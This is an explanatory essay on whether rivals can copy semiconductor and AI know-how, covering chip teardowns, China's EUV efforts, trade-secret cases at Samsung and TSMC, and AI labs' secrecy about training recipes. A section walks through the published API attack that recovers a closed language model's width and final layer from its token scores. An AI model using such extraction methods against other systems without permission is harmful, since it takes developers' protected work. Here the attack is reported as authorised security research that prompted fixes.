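Six months later a competitor, the research firm SemiAnalysis, reached much the same view. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), from the firm's new teardown laboratory, STEEL, compares the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process. The calculated densities were 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC and 107.7 million for TSMC. SemiAnalysis sells teardowns and was advertising its new laboratory, but the agreement between two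 rivals makes the basic finding fairly secure.

These dimensions can make SMIC's process look more advanced than it is. Its closest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, against 36 in a current Intel chip made with a much more advanced process, but the STEEL team calls this comparison cherry-picked. Working phones give a better idea of the gap. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work (calculation with whole numbers) than Huawei's fastest core, and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5.

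Huawei has since begun to stack its circuits. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports on the first phone chip to use what Huawei calls LogicFolding, which divides a block of logic between dies bonded face to face. Anyone who wants the full netlist of such a chip will presumably have to separate the dies and match thousands of tiny connections between them.

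### Who made the Ascend processors?

Huawei's Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's AI processors, so their origin matters more to export-control officials than a phone chip's does. News reports named SMIC as the maker of the Ascend 910B, as did *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, a Tom's Hardware article about photographs of the dies. The photographs showed fewer cores than on the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made, along with other changes. They were good evidence of a new design but did not show which factory had produced it.

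TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, found a TSMC die in its processor, and published an analysis of the processor on 9 October 2024, according to Asia Times. Reuters' *Exclusive-TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (2024) says TechInsights warned TSMC before publishing, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. A source told Reuters that the die was one of several in the package (The Japan Times, 2024).

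Both companies said that TSMC had made nothing for Huawei since 2020. This could be true of direct orders, because another customer may have ordered the dies and passed them on. A Taiwanese official said that TSMC stopped shipments to one mainland client in mid-October. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* had reasonably argued that it was impossible to get such a complex design past TSMC through an intermediary, but the die on the card was stronger evidence.

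SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 2.9 million dies reached Huawei, enough to supply both the 910B and its successor, the 910C. The teardown couldn't show this number because it covered only one card.

TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), by 3 October TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, together with parts from Samsung and SK hynix. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*. A few samples can't show what share of all 910Cs have foreign dies. SemiAnalysis counts dies from both TSMC and SMIC in Huawei's output.

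### What the finished chip leaves out

Analysts can work out some of the hundreds of steps used to make a chip by examining the finished product. The ultraviolet light that SMIC uses can't print the most closely spaced lines directly, so the factory prints lines farther apart and then multiplies them by coating and etching. The STEEL team tried to work out the starting pattern for the Kirin 9030's fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors. Measurements from the processor cores alone fitted an odd pattern with two different pitches. When the team added measurements from a memory block, a simpler pattern that repeats every 128 nanometres, with its lines multiplied by four, fitted all the data.

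Analysts can sometimes infer the order of manufacturing steps from a finished chip. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the whole sequence and the complete set of masks, the stencils that carry the patterns. But a reconstruction is the analyst's best explanation, and two different sequences can leave very similar structures. The STEEL team could tell double from quadruple patterning in their cross-sections but wouldn't assign any layer to EUV, because the cross-sections didn't reveal the wavelength of the light. The conclusion that SMIC didn't use EUV therefore also depends on knowing that it couldn't buy the machines.

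Analysts can also misread what they see. The STEEL team at first thought one cut showed an unusual kind of graphics logic. A chemical analysis showed that they had missed the graphics block and cut into the memory beside it.

The settings used to make a chip are much harder to recover than the manufacturing steps. Many combinations of temperature, pressure and time could produce a film two nanometres thick, so a rival who measures the film learns what thickness to aim for but not which settings were used.

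Taking a chip apart doesn't reveal yield either, because factories sell only the chips that work, so outsiders estimate it in other ways. South Korea's Chosun Daily put SMIC's yield in its attempts to make the Ascend 910B at about 20% in June 2024, but that was a press report, not a measurement on a chip. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expected serious yield problems on N+3 because its wires are so close together. Epoch AI draws a similar inference from the newer Ascend 950, whose main dies Huawei reduced to about 400 square millimetres. A defect ruins less silicon when dies are smaller, which would help if SMIC now has to make most of them.

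Most of the software is also missing from the chip. Technicians can sometimes read out code stored permanently in a chip, as Torrance and James explain, but an AI processor depends on a compiler, which runs on other computers and translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) studied the Ascend 950PR by running test programs on it, which requires an intact chip, and by examining software that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released.

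### Disguises, keys and divided factories

Anyone with an electron microscope can measure the size of a chip's features, though designers can try to hide what the circuit does.

Camouflage uses logic cells that look alike but behave differently, for instance because some of their contacts are dummies that connect nothing. An analyst can't tell what such a cell does from a picture of it, and a few hundred of them make the number of possible circuits enormous. Designers use them sparingly because they usually take more space and power than ordinary cells. A newer approach tries to mislead the software that sorts gates into blocks. *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging* (2026) describes making a circuit's structure imitate something else so that the software mislabels it.

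Logic locking adds gates to the design so that the circuit works properly only after someone loads the right key, a string of ones and zeros. Without the key, extra chips that a factory made to sell on the side would be useless, and so would copies that a rival made from a recovered netlist. The weak point is storage, because every working chip on the market has to hold the key or receive it from somewhere.

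Split manufacturing protects a chip's design from the factory. One company makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a second company, which the designer trusts more, adds the upper layers, so the first never sees the whole circuit. This doesn't protect the design from a buyer, who has both parts in the finished chip. It also requires a second factory that can line up its wiring precisely on another company's wafers.

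These defences have done rather poorly in published tests. In the mid-2010s, researchers found general methods that defeated most existing locking schemes, and they have since broken many of the replacements. They have also identified camouflaged cells and recovered much of the missing wiring in split designs. Schemes that resist attack for longer tend to need more space and power or to protect only a small part of the circuit.

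There is no overall tally of successes and failures in defeating locking and camouflage. Karadağ and colleagues left this research out of their review because a typical paper deals with removing one specific disguise. They did cover a related protection, the encryption on chips whose circuits the customer sets by loading a file, and noted that researchers had often broken or bypassed it. But many of the tests of locking and camouflage used circuits far smaller than an AI processor, and an attacker facing billions of transistors would first need a nearly error-free netlist.

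## Why are chip factories and their machines hard to copy?

A rival who recovered an AI chip's entire circuit would still need a factory to make it, with machines and settings that can't be copied from the chip itself. Chinese companies have strong reasons to copy these machines and settings, since export controls keep them from buying the best machines. News investigations and criminal trials have revealed much about how people have tried to do this and what knowledge they managed to take.

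### How an EUV machine makes and steers its light

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

Ordinary lamps give off too little EUV light to be useful, so the machine produces it with a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons. A laser fires 50,000 times a second at droplets of molten tin flying through a vacuum chamber. In ASML's design, a weak pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one then vaporises it. The plasma reaches 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). A large curved mirror collects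 its light.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine steers the light through a vacuum using mirrors instead of lenses. The mask that carries the pattern is also a mirror. Plain polished metal would absorb nearly all the light too, so the manufacturer coats each mirror with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. The faint reflections from all the layers add together.

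Every reflection still loses some light. Suppose each mirror reflects 70% of what reaches it, and the light bounces eleven times on its way to the wafer:

0.7<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.02

Only about 2% of the light arrives. If each mirror reflected only 65%, less than 1% would arrive, and the factory would need either a light source more than twice as powerful or more than twice as much time to expose each wafer. A copy with slightly worse mirrors could therefore work in a laboratory but be far too slow for commercial use.

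The mirrors also have to be very smooth. According to heise online, if one were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car. Zeiss takes months to make each mirror. In the machine, the exploding tin throws off debris that can damage the mirrors.

### Why owning one machine isn't enough

One of ASML's most advanced machines is about the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tons. Someone who obtained one could take it apart and measure every piece, but they couldn't tell from the shape of a finished mirror how Zeiss polished it. To copy the machine, they would have to repeat the work of many suppliers, including Zeiss and the company that builds the lasers.

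Someone who had a complete set of perfect parts would still have to make them work together. Technicians must align the mirrors with one another and with the moving platforms that hold the mask and the wafer, then correct for heat and vibration, because each layer of a chip has to land within a few nanometres of the one below. ASML's engineers help customers install the machines and regularly maintain them. In heise online's view, an ASML machine would be worth little to a Chinese factory without that help. The engineers have presumably seen hundreds of faults in factories that the owner of a single machine would have to find and fix alone.

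### The Shenzhen prototype

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block such sales. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor. It generates EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not produced a working chip.

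Reuters based this account mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and neither the Chinese authorities nor Huawei answered its questions. The two described the machine as crude and its optics as well behind ASML's, which one wouldn't expect from propaganda. That makes their account easier to believe than a boast would be. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, publicly confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing EUV lithography.

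The Shenzhen team consists largely of former ASML engineers, including some who had recently retired. One veteran received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound, he recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases, and his employers told him to use those names. Nobody outside was to know what the team was building, or even that they were there.

They were part of a wider recruitment drive that China began in 2019, which offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, left the Netherlands in April 2021, according to Asia Times. His team at a Shanghai institute later filed eight patents on EUV light sources within 18 months. Reuters' sources thought reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML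 veterans.

The engineers salvaged some parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the real buyer. Two sources said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Canon said it wasn't aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to put them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus. The films presumably serve as a record of skills that are hard to describe in writing.

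The team couldn't fit its machine into the space ASML uses, so it made the prototype many times larger to get more power. The optics are still the main weakness. An institute in Changchun brought the EUV light into the machine's optical system, which let the prototype start working, but nobody in China has matched Zeiss's mirrors.

ASML has had little success stopping departing employees from taking its know-how with them. European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support, according to court documents.

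China's timetable is much shorter than ASML's was. ASML had a working prototype in 2001. Research partners such as Imec in Belgium began installing machines in 2006, but Samsung and TSMC did not start using them for commercial chips until 2018 and 2019, after ASML had spent billions of euros and almost run out of money. The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, three years after its completion. People close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. At ASML's pace, commercial production would begin around 2043.

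This comparison is rough. Making a few working chips is much easier than producing them commercially, and Reuters gives no date for when China might begin commercial production. ASML also had to find out whether the technology could work at all. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, points out that China isn't starting from zero because commercial machines now exist. He would consider it meaningful progress if the Chinese light source were powerful and reliable and didn't cause too much contamination.

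Power still appeared to be a problem in 2026. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that in October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype, which the company says has 90% Chinese-made components. Commercial machines use light sources of several hundred watts. If only 2% of the light gets past the mirrors, a 15-watt source would deliver 0.3 watts to the wafer. The start-up promises a commercial product in three to five years. Its source may not be the most powerful in China, since the power of the Shenzhen machine is secret.

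The experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. He says China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production.

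### Chinese machines with German lenses

In July 2026, Potkin reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. These machines have water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print smaller patterns. They matter for AI because factories can use them to make more advanced chips by exposing the same chip layer several times, as SMIC has done.

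Planned output is small, at about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to the news site The Information. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* gives a goal of twelve by the end of 2026 for Yuliangsheng, a start-up whose teams Aishengna has absorbed. The two companies share an address, so these may be competing forecasts for the same machine. ASML still made about 16% of its sales in China in the first half of 2026, and chipmakers there continue to buy its less advanced DUV machines in large numbers.

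*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times investigation that reported Zeiss projection lenses in the Yuliangsheng machine. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses probably reached China indirectly. If the report is right, even the leading Chinese design for an older kind of machine needs the part the Shenzhen team has found hardest to copy.

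A machine that prints one good wafer isn't ready for a factory. JP Morgan analysts said it also needs good yield, speed, reliability and overlay (how accurately each layer lines up with the last) over thousands of wafers. Engineers can only improve these by running the machine in production, but a factory loses money whenever an unproven machine ruins its wafers. Huawei has been trying to solve this problem by investing in the toolmakers, helping them get their machines into Chinese factories, and testing Yuliangsheng's machines on its own production lines. A Bernstein analyst described Huawei's role as project management for thousands of suppliers and customers.

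### A thousand steps that all have to work

The machines are only part of a factory's know-how. Suppose a process recipe has 1,000 steps and each step leaves a given chip undamaged 99.9% of the time. If the failures are independent, the share of chips that survive all the steps is:

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37

If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 37% of the chips work. At 99.99% per step, the yield would be 90%. At 99%, about four chips in 100,000 would work. Real factories are more complicated, because defects come in clusters, large chips tend to have more of them, and some steps are much riskier than others. But small differences in reliability explain why a competitor could know every step and still lose money on every wafer, and why TSMC's engineers spend years on improvements that would look trivial one at a time.

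A recipe also doesn't transfer perfectly between factories. Two furnaces of different makes may need different settings to grow the same film, and an engineer who changes one step may have to adjust several later ones. Criminal cases in South Korea give some idea of how much work these adjustments take.

### Twelve notebook pages from Samsung

Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing its 18-nanometre process for DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers, and in 2016 became the first company to succeed. That year, a Chinese local government helped set up ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in Hefei. CXMT began mass-producing comparable memory in 2023. South Korean prosecutors, who charged ten people in December 2025, say CXMT built its process on Samsung's recipe. They also say this gave CXMT a foundation for its work on high-bandwidth memory,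 which AI processors need.

The document at the centre of the case is Samsung's Process Recipe Plan, which lists about 600 steps with the machines and settings for each. Yang reported for Reuters that, according to prosecutors, a researcher leaving for CXMT copied it by hand. Diep (2025), in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, writes that the researcher thought Samsung would easily notice if he copied files or took photographs. He used a Samsung-issued notebook to avoid making the company's security staff suspicious, and his notes filled twelve pages.

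A former colleague, an engineer surnamed Jeon, had spent 28 years at Samsung before he joined CXMT to plan its equipment purchases. *100% 삼성 것* ("100% Samsung's") (Chae, 2026) relays his account from the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. Jeon said CXMT's own first recipe was poor, but after the researcher with the notebook joined, the company quickly completed a 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps afterwards. In 2018 it ordered the equipment for a whole production line at once, for 1.5 trillion won. Jeon thought nobody would take that risk without a recipe that was certain to work.

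Jeon had a motive to tell the judges what they wanted to hear. He denied the charges throughout his first trial, received a seven-year sentence in April 2026 and confessed only on appeal. Most of the other defendants say they didn't know about any theft and that the Korean engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memory. But prosecutors compared the two companies' documents and found a 98.2% match, which is harder to dismiss. People working from memory might well reproduce the same general sequence, but surely not nearly all the same details.

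Even with the recipe, CXMT took about seven years to reach mass production, longer than Samsung took to develop the process. The comparison is a little unfair, since Samsung already had decades of experience and CXMT was building a company from nothing. But the prosecutors say CXMT also had to adjust the recipe to its own equipment and test it again. During this period, it obtained more DRAM technology from SK hynix through a supplier.

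Investigators discovered the handwritten recipe only years later, in photographs on a server they searched for a different case. That case concerned a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim, CXMT's first head of development, who later organised a project with a Chinese investor to build chipmaking furnaces. Biz Hankook's *State secrets stacked away on a server bound for China* reports that his partners printed 1,120 blueprints from the Korean toolmaker Eugene Technology and took a list of more than 3,200 parts with their costs and suppliers. They put the material on a server in South Korea so that nobody had to carry it through an airport. The Chinese company's engineers redrew the blueprints as their own, until an insider gave the server's contents to prosecutors. After a retrial in 2026, Kim received six years and four months in prison.

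### Photographs of TSMC's files

TSMC discovered a leak through routine monitoring nearly two years after it began. Chen Li-ming had worked on improving yield at TSMC before joining the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese manufacturer of chipmaking machines. In August 2023 he met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a file about the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop and let Chen photograph the screen, according to Domino Theory's account of the court's summary of the facts. In May 2025 another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, opened a confidential file from home so that Chen could photograph it.

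A third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password and sent Chen Li-ming pictures from the company database. Some concerned the 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, the generation after the 2-nanometre process.

TSMC eventually noticed "abnormal access" to confidential files and went to prosecutors on 8 July 2025. According to Taiwanese press reports relayed by TrendForce (2025), employees had repeatedly opened 2-nanometre data for exactly three minutes at a time. Estimates of the number of photographs range from more than 700 (TechNode, *Three TSMC employees arrested for 2nm tech leak*, 2025) to nearly a thousand.

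Chen Li-ming wanted to help his new employer, Tokyo Electron, sell etching machines, which cut patterns into the layers of a chip, for TSMC's newest production lines. The files showed how etching equipment performed in the 2-nanometre process, so Tokyo Electron could use them to see where its own machines fell short. The company already knew a lot about TSMC's plans. Its chief executive has said that customers share ten-year technology roadmaps with it (Mochizuki and Wu, 2025, *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan’s Tokyo Electron on hot seat*). Toolmakers have to know years ahead what their customers will need, which makes it hard for a chip factory to keep its process completely to itself.

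On 27 April 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Wu and Ko had confessed, and TSMC had forgiven them in writing. The court fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) for failing to supervise its employee, but suspended the fine on condition that the subsidiary pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the state (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*). In July the Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*.

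A manager at the subsidiary received a suspended sentence, which she is appealing, for deleting some of the photographs. Tokyo Electron says it found no evidence of a leak to third parties, and that neither it nor the court found any organised involvement by the company. TSMC told the court that its secrets had gone no further than the subsidiary and its Japanese parent. Both companies had reasons to reassure their customers, but no evidence has emerged that a rival chipmaker got the files. Investigators did, however, find some of TSMC's information in the subsidiary's cloud storage.

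### How factories divide and watch their secrets

Chip companies try to limit how many employees can see much of a process. ASML lets only selected staff see its EUV know-how. Samsung says it restricts customers' information to authorised people, automatically blocks outgoing emails that contain it, and requires executives to approve the measures that protect its core technologies. Eugene Technology has tightened access to its blueprints and monitored employees' printing more closely since the theft.

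The Chinese projects use the same methods, often more strictly. Huawei keeps its semiconductor teams apart so that no team knows what the others are doing. Staff on the more sensitive work have limited access to their phones, and many sleep on site during the week.

Factories also record who opens which file, but these logs don't show whether someone photographed the screen or copied it into a notebook. TSMC's monitoring worked because the pattern of access was unusual. A careful employee who opened only the files needed for the job, at normal times, would have been much harder to detect. The logs are also misleading when someone uses another person's password.

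Dividing the recipe also has a limit, because someone has to make all the steps work together. An engineer who looks after one furnace doesn't need the etching settings, but a factory can't easily hide the whole sequence from the people who design it. The researcher who copied Samsung's recipe did this kind of work, which the company calls process architecture.

### What moved on paper and what moved with people

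In all these cases, the files and notes contained details that a factory had already put into numbers: the order of the steps, the machine settings, the dimensions of the parts and the performance a machine had to reach. This information was valuable mainly to people who already knew how to use it. Tokyo Electron had its own etching specialists, who could see from a few photographs what to improve.

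CXMT had to hire people with the right skills. Prosecutors say that three members of a later development team earned three to five times their Samsung salaries for four to six years, between 1.5 and 3 billion won each. CXMT probably wouldn't have needed to pay so much for so long if the twelve pages had been enough. The engineers' experience probably mattered most when a step that worked at Samsung failed on CXMT's equipment. The trials don't show exactly how much the recipe and the engineers each contributed, because many of the engineers arrived at about the same time as the recipe.

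Theft of know-how is also much harder to prove in court when the know-how moves only in someone's head. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had joined Intel, and said he had very likely leaked its secrets. It based the suit on his noncompete agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025). Taiwanese prosecutors are also investigating.

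In Shenzhen, the knowledge came mostly from people, who also had second-hand parts to work from. But the engineers from ASML could bring only what they had learned there. They had worked with Zeiss's mirrors for years but never had to make one, which is probably why the Chinese machine has a working light source but poor optics.

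## How much of a training recipe can outsiders work out?

Even with Samsung's recipe, CXMT needed about seven years to reach mass production. A training recipe is much easier to use, because anyone who has the code, the data and enough AI chips can run it. Outsiders can also infer parts of it without hiring insiders or stealing it, though these aren't always the most valuable parts.

### What a recipe contains

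Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and solve problems.

For pretraining, the developer chooses sources of text, filters out junk and duplicates, and decides how much of each kind of text to include. It also designs the architecture, the arrangement of the model's calculations, including how many layers it has and how wide they are. It then makes scaling choices, such as whether to use a fixed amount of computing power to train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more.

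Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer needs tasks of the right difficulty and graders that the model can't easily fool. These are part of the developer's know-how, as is its record of failed experiments.

### From a long paper to "not disclosed"

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper in 2020. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said that GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. The report gave no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method. OpenAI's reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

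OpenAI did tell its rivals one useful thing about scaling. It had trained small models, fitted a curve to their results and used it to predict how well GPT-4 would do:

L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the model's error in predicting text, and c is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. The prediction was accurate even though the small models used as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. But OpenAI didn't publish a, b or c, and it drew its graph with GPT-4's computing power set to 1, which hid the real amount. Rivals learned that they could use small, cheap training runs to plan a huge one, but they had to fit their own curves.

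Since then, OpenAI has spread its documentation across system cards (safety reports on new models), launch posts and product pages, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026).

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models, and the average score was about 41. IBM got 95, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies did worst on the 34 questions about what goes into a model, where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got three points or fewer.

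| Share of points earned | IBM | DeepSeek | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquires data | 100% | 17% | 33% | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| What the data consist of | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing power | 100% | 44% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| The model itself, including architecture | 100% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The first 29 questions in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 model, are about data and computing power. OpenAI earned a point on one of them, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. Most of the other answers, including those on the size of the dataset and the number of chips, are "Not disclosed".

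About half the companies describe their training stages and the purpose of each, and seven list the abilities they targeted in post-training. No question specifically covers reinforcement learning graders or failed experiments, and leading developers rarely publish either.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers replaced many questions and made others stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025), and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute. Wan and colleagues conclude from IBM's score that secrecy is mostly a company's own choice. But IBM gives away less by being open than OpenAI would, because its model cost only about $10 million to build.

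The index covers models from the first half of 2025, but newer documents look similar. The system card for Claude Fable 5 calls its training data a "proprietary mix" of public information, other datasets and synthetic data. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) gives the dates of its web data collection (March 2024 to July 2026) but says only that its crawlers may encounter most kinds of publicly available content.

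Developers of open-weight models also withhold much of the recipe. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases against 24 of the index's questions about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points, and none came with training code or enough detail to rebuild the dataset. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its early models to 3 for V4-Flash. Meta named the sources and proportions of its data for the first Llama model but gave only broader categories for later models. The audit doesn't cover post-training, where DeepSeek has been most open.

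### What papers, speeds and chips reveal

Much of what outsiders know comes from what developers choose to publish. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its layers and measure their width, even if the developer's report omits them. The training data are harder to recover. Researchers have extracted individual examples from models' outputs, but a few passages aren't enough to work out how the developer chose and mixed trillions of tokens.

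Outsiders studying a closed model can start with its speed, which limits how many weights it can use per token. To write a token, the chips have to read from memory every weight the model uses for it. Suppose a service writes 100 tokens a second for one customer, using eight chips that can each read 3 terabytes a second. The chips can then read at most 240 gigabytes per token, or about 240 billion weights at one byte each. But an outsider has to guess the number of chips, and the calculation fails if a smaller model drafts several tokens at a time, as some services allow. Prices are a weaker clue, because a company may sell at a loss or take a large profit.

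Purchases of chips give a rough idea of training compute. Suppose a company is known to have 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and an outsider guesses that it ran them at 40% of full speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds):

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The answer would be half as large if the true figures were 30% and 60 days, and about 70% larger if they were 50% and 120 days. The company may also have used many of those chips for experiments or for serving customers. For the same reason, someone who knew only a company's total spending could easily misjudge the size of its training runs. IBM told Wan and colleagues that only $2 million of the $10 million it spent went on the final pretraining run, while another company, Writer, spent about $6 million of its $7–8 million on computing power for its model.

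### Measuring a model through its API

Some APIs used to reveal more than their owners intended. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could work out a closed model's exact width from the scores it gave to possible next tokens.

A tiny model might have a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. Just before it answers, it has reduced the prompt to two numbers, from which it calculates a score for each token. Every set of five scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same two fixed lists. Once an observer has seen two sets that aren't multiples of each other, every later set will be a weighted sum of those two, so the observer can conclude that the width is 2 without seeing inside the model.

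A real model works the same way:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is a list of h hidden numbers, W is the model's final layer, and z is the list of scores for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the smallest LLaMA model, for example, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the 32,000 scores vary in only 4,096 independent directions. As an outsider collects more sets of scores, the number of independent directions grows until it reaches h, the model's width. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the number stopped at the correct width of 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, they got 757 and found that the model used only 757 of its dimensions.

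Commercial APIs showed only the top few scores, but they let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The team combined these two features to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers measured five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which cost $1 and $2 to measure. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were correct and asked the team not to publish those for GPT-3.5. The team also recovered the whole final layer of ada and babbage, apart from an unavoidable mathematical ambiguity, for $4 and $12. They estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but didn't try.

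OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues had independently found the same weakness at about the same time, so keeping quiet about it probably wouldn't have protected the companies for long. Carlini and colleagues also suggested padding the final layer with noise to make the model look wider than it is.

The width is a clue to a model's total size, but it doesn't reveal the training data or the reinforcement learning. The team saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, because the layers below don't combine their inputs as simply. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the shape of the scores can sometimes reveal a narrower stage one layer deeper, but this still reveals little of the training recipe.

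### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best test of secrecy so far began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, and that o1 improved with more training and with more time to think. It didn't publish the algorithm, the tasks or the graders. It also hid the model's reasoning traces, partly for competitive reasons, and showed users only summaries.

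Many outside researchers guessed that o1 relied on an elaborate method, such as searching through many possible lines of reasoning or using a second model to grade every step. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1, it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper explaining the surprisingly simple method it had used to train the model.

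For its first experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model that had only been through pretraining and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. The model tried each problem several times. The grader gave points for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning in the right format, but didn't judge the reasoning itself. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

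advantage = (attempt's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over thousands of steps, the model began to write longer reasoning and check its own work, though nobody had given it examples of either. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

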